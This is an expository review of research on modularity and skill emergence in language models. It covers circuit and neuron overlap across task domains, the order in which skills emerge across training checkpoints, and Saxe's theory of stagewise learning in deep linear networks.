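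Differences in circuit size complicate the comparison. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained on average 0.71 per cent of a model's edges, and the one for naming colours contained 3 per cent. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much of each circuit lay inside another, and found that functional circuits generally did not contain the formal ones.

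This also counts against the idea that functional circuits overlap with formal ones only because the model has to read the question. As a further check, the researchers examined two tasks that involve no grammar: solving arithmetic problems written in symbols and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

Some of the overlap comes from parts that appear in every circuit, including all the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that transform information at each position. But leaving out the edges common to all the circuits reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

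Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they used cross-task faithfulness to group the tasks by which circuits could perform them. All the formal tasks fell into one cluster, separate from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every shared edge equally. If two grammar tasks depend mainly on the same few edges, but each also uses a hundred minor edges of its own, their circuits will have a low overlap. Each circuit may still perform part of the other's task because it contains the important edges. Two circuits can also share many minor edges without either being much use for the other's task. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it takes the importance of edges into account, though overlap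 is closer to the method neuroscientists use to identify the brain's language areas.

The divide is only partial. The circuit for one formal task typically recovered about a tenth of the model's performance on another (median 0.11). A circuit can also score well by leaving out components that work against the task, so high faithfulness doesn't guarantee that it contains the whole mechanism. The evidence suggests that formal tasks share some important components, but not that a single module performs them.

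### Four domains in larger models

Han and colleagues divided functional competence more finely, following the separate brain networks that neuroscientists have described for different kinds of reasoning. Their 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They studied six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko co-wrote both this paper and the one by Mahowald and colleagues.

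To find the neurons that matter for each task, they used *attribution patching*. The exact way to measure a neuron's effect is to replace its activity with the value it has on a different problem and see how the answer changes. That would take a separate run for every neuron, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons in their MLPs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

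1. The researchers write pairs of problems that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".
2. They run the model on both problems and record the activity of every neuron at the last token before the answer.
3. Working backwards through the network, they calculate how strongly a small change in each neuron's activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. This is the gradient.
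4. They multiply the difference in activity by the gradient, add up the results for all the pairs in the task, and keep the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores.

For neuron i, the score on one pair is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activity and L is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. If a neuron's activity is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron that responds to the difference between the problems but has no influence on the answer scores zero, as does an influential neuron that responds equally to both problems. The score is an estimate because it assumes that the preference changes in a straight line as the neuron's activity changes.

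The top neurons for two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by these overlaps, without domain labels, nearly recovered the four domains. The pattern held in all six models.

An overlap of 12.9 per cent within a domain means that two sets of equal size share about 23 per cent of their neurons, so even tasks from the same domain mostly had different top neurons. The overlap between domains is small, but it is well above the 0.05 per cent expected for two random sets of this size.

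Han and colleagues then tested the neurons by ablation. While the model worked on a problem from one task, they replaced the values of another task's top neurons with the values those neurons would have on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

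| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

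The overall average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. The evidence for a separate module is strongest for language, because ablating its neurons barely affected the other domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the ablation result was not statistically significant.

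The size of these losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative problem gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to their average activity, which removes information without misleading the model. The loss on other tasks in the same domain was 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and less than 2 for each of the other two domains. The differences between domains remained, but the model kept most of its ability. This means a model can often do without the top neurons, even though they can push it towards a wrong answer.

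Part of the overlap could come from how Han and colleagues posed the tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third case. Because the method records activity just before the answer, it may also pick out neurons that help produce a certain kind of answer, such as a number. Similar wording alone is an unlikely explanation, because when Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, they recovered the four domains much less well than when they grouped them by shared neurons. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons even after accounting for prompt similarity. A stricter test would present physical and social problems in exactly the same format, with the same possible answers.

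These results seem to conflict with those of Hanna and colleagues, who found little overlap among formal tasks. This may be partly because the two groups examined different amounts of the model. Han and colleagues looked at the most influential 0.1 per cent of neurons, while Hanna and colleagues included enough edges to recover 85 per cent of the model's performance. When Han and colleagues widened their selection, the contrast shrank.

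| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains some of this trend. But the trend also suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. The most influential neurons for a task may be fairly specific to its domain, while the wider mechanism that performs the task uses many components that other domains share. Han and colleagues did not test whether the neurons they identified were sufficient to perform any task, so they found specialised parts but not complete circuits.

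### Why specialised neurons might form

Han and colleagues propose that specialisation prevents interference. One explanation for specialised areas in the brain is that they save energy, since only a few neurons need to be active at a time. Han and colleagues point out that this can't explain their results, because nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using more neurons.

To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to work out who could have committed the crime, what motives the suspects had and whether a bullet could have passed through a window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the information could get mixed up. Training can also cause interference, because a change to shared weights that improves one skill may damage another. Using separate neurons for different skills reduces both problems.

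The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Han and colleagues examined only finished models, so they could not vary the amount of interference and see whether specialisation changed. A model might also develop different neurons for arithmetic and for descriptions of people's feelings because the two often appear in different kinds of text, even if it rarely needed both at once. Choosing between these explanations would require training similar models on different mixtures of text and following how the specialised neurons form.

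Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because it arose independently in brains and in language models. They compare this to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. But the six models are not independent cases, because all of them are transformers that learned to predict mostly human-written text. Some of their divisions may come from the way people write about different subjects.

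### Modules without a capability gap

The six models scored about equally well in all four domains, partly because Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model solved both versions of at least 60 per cent of the problems. They also analysed only the problems the model had solved. They had good reason for these restrictions, since a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for doing it that researchers could find. But this means they found specialised neurons in models with little or no gap between the domains, on problems those models could already solve.

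Researchers who attribute a gap to how a model is organised would have to show that the mechanism for the weaker skill is missing or faulty, and that fixing the problem closes the gap. Neither group tried to show this.

The results also don't settle whether modularity might help to close the gap, as Mahowald and colleagues suggested. If it does, models with a sharper division should be more capable, but the six models show no obvious sign of this. OLMo-2-32B had the sharpest division, with 5.9 times as much overlap within domains as between them, but qualified on only 35 of the 46 tasks, the fewest of any model. Qwen2.5-72B qualified on all 46 with a ratio of 4.1. However, six models are too few to establish a trend, and OLMo's ratio comes from a smaller set of tasks.

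The smaller models that Hanna and colleagues studied had gaps. The OLMo model chose the correct verb form 95 per cent of the time but correctly identified the contents of boxes only 42 per cent of the time. The Qwen model scored 98 and 99 per cent on the same tasks. Both are transformers with about 7 billion parameters, but they differ in design details and in training. Comparing how sharply each model separates formal from functional tasks would test the proposal more directly, but Hanna and colleagues report their similarity measures as averages over all five models.

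Han and colleagues compare their models with GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that has a large gap. It solved both versions of 77 per cent of the language problems, but only 3 per cent of the formal, 5 per cent of the physical and 9 per cent of the social ones. Guessing would solve both versions 25 per cent of the time. GPT-2 did worse than that on the last three kinds because it usually gave the same answer to both versions, which can't be right for both.

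In GPT-2, tasks from the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different domains. Most of this effect came from the language tasks. When Han and colleagues left them out, the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. GPT-2 therefore separated language from the other domains to some extent, but showed little sign of separating the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

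Han and colleagues use this comparison to show that their results don't simply come from the tasks or the method. It works well for that purpose, because GPT-2 should also have shown the four groups if the wording of the problems alone produced them. They also conclude that modular organisation depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. This is harder to establish with GPT-2, because attribution patching identifies neurons that move the model from one answer to the other, and GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both problems. The method would find little whether or not GPT-2 had specialised neurons too weak to change its answers.

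The comparison also can't show what produced the modules in the larger models. Those models have roughly two hundred to a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2. They also learned from different data and were later trained to follow instructions, which GPT-2 was not. Any of these differences could account for GPT-2's poor reasoning, its lack of modules or both. To separate the effects of size and data, researchers would have to train a small model on the same data as a large one, or train two models of the same size on different data, and then look for the same specialised neurons in each.

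## The order in which skills appear across checkpoints

Several developers now publish checkpoints from their training runs. By testing these in sequence, researchers can see when a model acquired each skill, which they can't learn from the finished model alone. If models acquire skills in much the same order, a partly trained model may lack a skill only because it hasn't reached that point in training.

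In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, skills emerge in a stable order during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. The order is similar from model to model, and simple skills come before the composite skills that depend on them.

### Ninety-one tasks and a shared order

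Liu and colleagues tested nine models from four families: OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters; an OLMo-3 model with 7 billion; Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion; and Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. The main comparison also includes a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, for a total of ten models and 45 pairs. They took about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens of training.

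The 91 tasks are short, and each has a single correct answer. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and identifying who received some apples in a sentence. The 38 composite tasks chain simple operations together. In one, the model turns "run" into "RUNNING", and in another it translates "hola" into English and spells the result backwards, giving "olleh".

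Liu and colleagues set the threshold for emergence at 80 per cent accuracy. For each pair of models, they ranked the tasks by emergence time and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged .81 across pairs and ranged from .64, between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model, to .93.

Copying and simple pronoun questions came first. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, followed by plurals and other word forms, and then by tasks that require knowledge, such as translation. Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came late or not at all.

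Some of these emergence times are imprecise because several tasks have only five or ten questions. A model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of answering at least nine out of ten correctly, so a high score by chance at one checkpoint can make a skill seem to emerge too early. But when Liu and colleagues required a model to meet the threshold at three checkpoints in a row, the average correlation was still .79.

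Tasks that a model never learns are a bigger problem, because they all tie for last place in its ranking. Suppose two models fail to learn the same 50 of 100 tasks and learn the other 50 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation over all 100 tasks would still be about .86. So some of the agreement may reflect which tasks are too hard for the models, rather than the order in which they learn the rest.

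### Why the choice of threshold matters

The agreement is much weaker under a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a certain fraction of its own best score on the task. The table gives the results for the nine original models under four definitions.

| A skill emerges when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Range across pairs | Amber and Crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .86 | .60 to .96 | .91 |
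| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 to .96 | .82 |
| Half of the model's own best score | .53 | .09 to .87 | .49 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | .50 | .08 to .77 | .63 |

Liu and colleagues defend the fixed thresholds. A model whose best score on a task is 10 per cent reaches half of its best at 5 per cent, when it still can't usefully do the task. They suggest that a model crosses a fixed threshold when its computation for a task starts to work, perhaps because a circuit has formed, and that this happens for tasks in the same order across models.

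That is reasonable, but a relative threshold also removes most of the shared last place. Any model that ever scores above zero reaches 80 per cent of its best score at some checkpoint, so almost every task gets its own emergence time. The drop from about .8 to about .5 could come from meaningless early scores, the loss of the shared last place, or both. Comparing only the tasks that both models eventually learned, with fixed thresholds, would help separate the two explanations.

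A fixed threshold can also make gradual progress look like a sudden gain. Suppose a model must get all five steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p. If errors on different steps are independent, its accuracy on the task is p⁵.

| Accuracy on one step | Accuracy on the five-step task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

If step accuracy starts at 70 per cent and rises by one percentage point per checkpoint, a one-step task reaches the 80 per cent threshold after 10 checkpoints and the five-step task after 26. For the 16 checkpoints in between, the model seems to have one skill and lack the other, although a single ability is improving steadily. The same effect can appear between two models. A model with 94 per cent step accuracy scores 73 per cent on the five-step task and one with 96 per cent scores 82 per cent, so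 only the second passes the threshold.

This example belongs to a debate about differences between large and small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such abilities were a "mirage" that appears only when researchers score models with nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, such as giving credit only if every step is right.

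*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whichever metric is used. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. Schaeffer's argument is therefore a reason to check any apparent jump with a second metric, but it doesn't rule out real jumps. The low score can also matter in itself, since a model that gets all five steps right only 17 per cent of the time is of little use to someone who needs all five.

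### Do composite skills come after their parts?

In 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), composite tasks emerged no earlier than their components. In 19 cases the composite came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. "No earlier" includes ties, which are likely when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart.

Liu and colleagues take this as support for a compositional order, but using an accuracy threshold would produce much the same result. If a model changes words into their "-ing" form with 85 per cent accuracy and capitalises them with 85 per cent accuracy, it has passed the threshold on both. It will do both correctly only about 72 per cent of the time, so it reaches the threshold on the composite later. This would happen even if learning one operation didn't help the model learn the other or combine them.

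The exceptions are harder to explain this way, since a model that can't perform a step should not be able to perform a chain that includes it. All three composites that emerged before both of their components involve finding a first letter. The separate test of that skill uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks mostly use single words, so the separate test may be harder than the step it is meant to represent. To show that a composite skill depends on a component, researchers would have to prevent a model from learning the component and see whether the composite fails to emerge.

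### Predicting a learning curve from other tasks

Liu and colleagues also asked whether tasks that a model handles in similar ways have similar learning curves. They gave the model several examples of a task, recorded its internal activity just before it answered, and averaged that activity over the prompts it answered correctly. The resulting list of numbers, called a function vector, roughly describes how the model performs the task internally.

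They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracy on the other tasks:

â(t) = Σ wⱼ aⱼ(t), summed over the other tasks j

Here aⱼ(t) is the accuracy on task j at checkpoint t. The weights wⱼ depend on how similar the function vectors are and stay the same at every checkpoint. For 26 composite tasks, the average R² (the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves) ranged from .68 to .84 across the nine models, and the average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. For one OLMo-2 model, R² was .99 on the task of translating French words into English capitals.

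The R² is easier to achieve than it may seem. Accuracy on most tasks rises during training, so any prediction that rises at about the right time will correlate well with the actual curve, even if it is consistently too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error grew for every model. For the smallest Pythia model, it grew from 20 to 30 percentage points, even though the R² rose from .68 to .72. The best predictors of a composite task therefore include other composites, some of which are close variants, such as the same translation in lower case.

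The method also uses the other tasks' scores at the same checkpoints it predicts, so it is not a forecast. It leaves out tasks with nearly flat curves, mostly compositions involving backwards spelling that the models almost never got right. It can help estimate when a model acquired a skill, but it provides little evidence about which skills a model will never acquire.

### Sudden changes in a smooth loss curve

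During training, developers usually watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Averaged over all the data, the loss tends to fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this average hides many sudden improvements. If different examples improve suddenly at different times, the average can still fall smoothly.

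Researchers trained a small transformer, with three layers and 9 million parameters, to add three-digit numbers. One skill this requires is carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped the digits of the answers by how the loss on each fell during training, the groups largely matched the digits' positions, such as the thousands column. No group isolated carrying. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51 per cent of the digits required one.

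A single digit can depend on several skills, so Kangaslahti and colleagues also divided the change in its loss into parts. Training moves all of a network's weights at once, but this movement can be written as a sum of movements in separate directions. Their method, called POLCA, estimates how much each direction changes the loss:

change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss in direction b × distance moved in direction b) + a correction for curvature

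If the loss has a slope of −0.5 in one direction and the weights move 0.2 that way, the loss falls by 0.1. Movement in another direction might raise it by 0.08, leaving a total fall of only 0.02, which would hide most of the first improvement.

Grouping the digits by these separate parts produced one group in which 97 per cent of the digits required a carry. Over a third of the groups showed a sudden change after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on the undivided loss. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups with grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

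The 97 per cent figure is for the purest group, and the method produces separate groups for each of many directions, so it has more chances to find a pure one. A sudden change in one direction also doesn't mean the model suddenly became better at adding. The undivided loss stayed fairly smooth for the digits that required a carry. The study gives good evidence that distinct changes can happen while the loss looks smooth, at least in small models. It doesn't establish that a test of the model's answers would detect them.

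The five-step task makes smooth progress look like a jump, and averaging over many examples can hide real jumps in a smooth curve. The shape of an accuracy or loss curve is therefore not enough to tell how the underlying skill developed.

### Features that keep changing after accuracy levels off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed the mechanism for making verbs agree with their subjects. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" came before agreement across a distracting clause.

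Liu and colleagues could not have seen this sequence, because it ended before most of their checkpoints. Skills that a model learns in its first few billion tokens would all appear to emerge together in their data. The spacing of their checkpoints could also hide differences in the order in which models learn their earliest skills.

To compare what happens inside different checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues trained a *crosscoder*. This is a separate network that learns to describe the activity of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to plural nouns, for example. They estimated how much switching off each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and then calculated how this effect was divided among the checkpoints:

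share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| ÷ sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

One Pythia feature responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its effect was split across three checkpoints, with a share of 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion. A feature that responds to the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the same checkpoints. A third feature, which responds to prepositions, had almost its entire effect at the last checkpoint.

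Early in training, many of the most important features responded to particular words or fragments. Later in training, the important features more often responded to grammatical classes. This change continued after accuracy had levelled off, so two checkpoints can be equally good at agreement and still rely partly on different features. In BLOOM, some features specific to one language were replaced by features shared by several. The overlap grew most among languages written in the Latin alphabet, and less for Hindi and Arabic.

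This is evidence that the mechanism behind a skill isn't complete when the skill first appears. It is less certain how the mechanism changed, because Bayazit and colleagues examined only a middle layer, estimated the features' effects instead of removing each one, and relied partly on their own judgement to decide what a feature responds to. Features from early checkpoints were especially hard to interpret, which could make the shift towards recognisable grammar look larger than it was.

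Parts of a mechanism can also form before a skill emerges. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts, such as what Alice eats and what Bob eats, and then asked about one person. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the internal response to the question was at first organised by the person's name. By 42 billion tokens of training, it was organised by the position of the relevant fact in the list, but the model could not yet answer reliably.

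Comparing one skill's behaviour with another's internal activity can produce a misleading order, because behaviour and internal activity develop on different schedules. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. By about 100 million tokens, Pythia models began to prefer forms such as "books" over "book" after "I love". For meaning, however, the researchers measured how closely a word's internal representation resembled its final version, and this similarity began to rise only after a billion tokens. A representation can keep changing long after a model can use the word correctly, so the similarity could rise later even if the model learned forms and meanings at the same time.

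### What a shared order says about a gap

If every model learns copying before translation, researchers will find checkpoints that can copy but not translate, and none that can translate but not copy. This pattern is a single dissociation, and a difference in difficulty between the two tasks is enough to explain it.

Shallice's argument about the amount of brain damage also applies to the amount of training. Two checkpoints from the same run can form a double dissociation under his stricter condition only if the model gets worse at one skill and better at the other between them.

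Two models can still show a double dissociation, because they learn skills in similar but not identical orders. If there were no ties, a rank correlation of .81 would mean that roughly one in five pairs of tasks appeared in opposite orders. Suppose one model learns plurals before capital cities and another learns capital cities before plurals. A researcher who tests each model after it has learned its first skill but before it has learned its second will find a double dissociation, which longer training would remove. Differences in data or design can cause such reversals, but so can noisy tests or the random seed alone.

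If models tend to learn skills in the same order, that order helps identify which gaps need a special explanation. A model early in training can usually copy text before it can do multistep arithmetic. The reverse would be surprising and would justify a closer look at the model's data, its design or the test. A gap also needs another explanation when scores stay near zero for a trillion tokens, as they often did for backwards spelling. Models may struggle with that task because they receive words in pieces instead of letter by letter.

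### How far do data and architecture move the order?

The six models that Han and colleagues studied and the ten that Liu and colleagues compared are all transformers trained mostly on human-written text. Their agreement could come from the architecture, from the text, from the objective of predicting the next token, or from how hard the tasks are for almost any learner. To separate these causes, researchers need models that differ in only one respect.

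Amber and Crystal come closest to a test of the effect of training data. *LLM360* (2023) describes Amber as a general English model and Crystal (then called CrystalCoder) as a model trained specifically for code. With the 80 per cent threshold, the correlation between their emergence orders was .87. Correlations between the other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models ranged from .83 to .93, and Crystal's order correlated slightly more strongly with those of both OLMo models of that size than with Amber's. The emphasis on code therefore seems to have changed the order very little.

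The pair is a weak test, however. According to *Crystal* (2024), the LLM360 project favours public web datasets and established design conventions, so the two models' training may be more alike than their purposes suggest. The models may also differ in more than their data. None of the 91 tasks involves writing code, the skill that extra code in the training data would be most likely to affect.

Size seems to matter more. The largest OLMo-2 model had a correlation of .93 with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, but only .72 with the 1-billion-parameter one. The lower correlation may be partly because smaller models never learn some of the tasks, which moves those tasks to the end of their rankings.

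Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, made a better-controlled comparison of architectures. They trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, and matched models saw the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at it. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the probabilities that different models gave to words in ordinary sentences correlated at .93 or higher, even across designs.

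All three designs also went through similar phases. At first their predictions mainly followed how common each word is, then which words tend to come after the previous word, and then which tend to come after longer sequences. The same phases appeared in transformers trained on two different collections of text, though at different times. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the objective of predicting the next word may be the largest influence on this progression.

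This result is strong evidence that a model doesn't need a transformer's attention to follow this general course, but weaker evidence about skills. Three simple measures (how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close it is in meaning to the context) explained at least half of the variation in the models' predictions at almost every stage. Two models could therefore agree closely about most words and still differ on the few that require arithmetic or careful reading.

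*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) measured skills directly, using the grammatical contrasts in BLiMP. Models with different architectures had highly correlated learning curves, so the similar order in which they learned grammar was not specific to one architecture. At first they responded to which words were present and largely ignored word order. They then relied on short sequences of words, and later became more sensitive to sentence structure.

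There is no comparable evidence here for arithmetic, translation or reasoning. The Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models below 410 million because they performed poorly. Testing whether architecture changes the order in which these later skills appear would require checkpoints from much larger non-transformer models, trained on the same text as a transformer of the same size.

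## Why a single network can learn in stages

A network can learn one skill long before another without having separate parts for the two. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, using a network simple enough that they can calculate the whole course of its training. It learns some things abruptly and long before others. If a model learns plurals long before translation, separate parts that develop at different times are therefore only one possible reason.

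### Splitting the data into patterns

The network learns which properties each of four living things has. Its input identifies one of them, and its target output is 1 for each property that living thing has and 0 for each it lacks.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
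| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A hidden layer sits between input and output. The network is *linear*, which means that each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the output for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

A shallow network with a single set of weights, W = W₂W₁, computes the same output. The hidden layer therefore adds nothing to what the network can express, but it changes how the network learns.

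Singular value decomposition splits the table into independent patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to a set of properties, and its strength s measures how much of the table it accounts for. The strongest of the four patterns in this table covers what all the items have in common (s ≈ 2.65). The next distinguishes animals from plants (s ≈ 1.73), and the last two distinguish canary from salmon and oak from rose (s = 1 each).

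### How fast each pattern grows

Suppose that the first layer carries a pattern with weight u and the second layer carries it with weight v. The network has then learned the pattern to a strength of a = uv, and its error on the pattern is ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other:

τ du/dt = v(s − uv)

τ dv/dt = u(s − uv)

Here τ sets the unit of time and is longer when the training steps are smaller. Weights that start out small are roughly equal, so u² and v² are both close to a. The product uv changes at the rate u·dv/dt + v·du/dt, which gives

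τ da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

The factor (s − a) is the part of the pattern that the network has yet to learn. The factor a produces the stages. While a is tiny, growth is slow however large the error is, because each weight's correction passes through the other weight. In this early period, a pattern with s = 4 doubles four times while a pattern with s = 1 doubles once. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of a pattern from a starting strength a₀:

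t = (τ / 2s) × ln((s − a₀) / a₀)

With a₀ = 0.01, this is (τ/8) × ln 399, or about 0.75τ, for s = 4. For s = 1 it is (τ/2) × ln 99, or about 2.3τ.

| Training time | Share learned of the strong pattern (s = 4) | Share learned of the weak pattern (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75τ | 50% | 4% |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% |
| 1.5τ | over 99% | 17% |
| 2.3τ | over 99% | 50% |
| 4τ | over 99% | 97% |

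A researcher who tested only the checkpoint at 1.5τ would find one ability almost perfect and the other nearly absent. The same two layers learn both patterns by the same rule, so the gap comes entirely from the patterns' different strengths in the data.

In the shallow network, a pattern's learned strength b grows according to τ db/dt = s − b. This equation lacks the deep network's extra factor, so the shallow network learns half of either pattern after about 0.7τ. Depth, which is part of the architecture, thus creates a temporary gap between two skills that both networks can fully learn.

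The size of the starting weights also affects the timing. If a₀ is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the half-way points move to 1.3τ and 4.6τ, and the interval between them roughly doubles. Reversing the order is much harder, because the weak pattern would have to start at a strength of about 0.18 while the strong one started at 0.01.

A similar gap can be permanent. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows that a network with fewer hidden units than patterns learns only the strongest ones. With a single hidden unit, it would learn the pattern with s = 4 and never the one with s = 1. Its final state would look much like the wider network's checkpoint at 1.5τ, but only the wider network would improve with more training.

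### Broad distinctions first, with errors on the way

In the table of living things, the distinction between animals and plants involves all four items, while the one between canary and salmon involves only two. The broader distinction is stronger, so the network learns it first. Saxe and colleagues prove that this holds for data from a branching tree, in which each property passes down the branches with a small chance of changing at every step. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, one of the patterns the theory is meant to explain.

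The order depends on the data, however. Saxe and colleagues also construct hierarchies in which middle-level groups, such as birds and fish, differ so much that the network learns the middle level first.

Learning in this order produces temporary errors. Each of the network's answers is a sum of contributions from the patterns it has learned so far. If it finished each pattern before starting the next, its answers about flying would change as follows:

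| Patterns learned so far | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What all items share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Also canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a while, the network partly attributes flight to salmon, although no training example does. In practice the stages overlap, so this error peaks below 0.5. Saxe and colleagues compare the mistake to children's belief that worms have bones. The network's total error never rises, because learning the difference between animals and plants improves enough other answers to make up for the mistake about salmon. The shallow network never makes such errors, because it moves steadily towards the right answer on every property.

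These errors mean that two checkpoints from one run can form a double dissociation. Before training, the network outputs about zero for everything, so its output is correct for whether salmon can fly but wrong for whether they can move. After it has learned to separate animals from plants, its output is correct for movement but partly wrong for flight. This pair meets Shallice's stricter condition, though the untrained network is right about flight only by accident.

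### Are the patterns modules?

Saxe and colleagues found that individual hidden neurons respond to a mixture of distinctions, and that the mixtures differ between networks with different starting weights. Ablating one neuron would therefore usually weaken several distinctions.

Each pattern has its own direction in the activity of the whole hidden layer. Removing one direction would delete one pattern and leave the rest intact, so someone could reasonably call these directions emergent modules. But they wouldn't explain why the network learns in stages, because the shallow network learns the same independent patterns at nearly the same time.

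The theory proves that a network can learn in stages without a separate set of neurons for each skill. Language models may still have such sets, so the theory is consistent with the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found in six language models.

The growth law also holds only when the training steps and starting weights are small, the two layers start with similar strengths, and the inputs are uncorrelated. It doesn't describe a network that already has substantial knowledge when training begins, so it can't be applied directly to the later training of a language model.

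Many skills are beyond a linear network. In the XOR task, neither number alone correlates with the answer, so every pattern has a strength of zero and the equation predicts that the network learns nothing. Saxe and colleagues say their model also can't capture abilities such as reasoning about other minds and working out who did what in an event. In their 2013 paper, they found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network on one task, but they caution that the similarity probably depends on the task.

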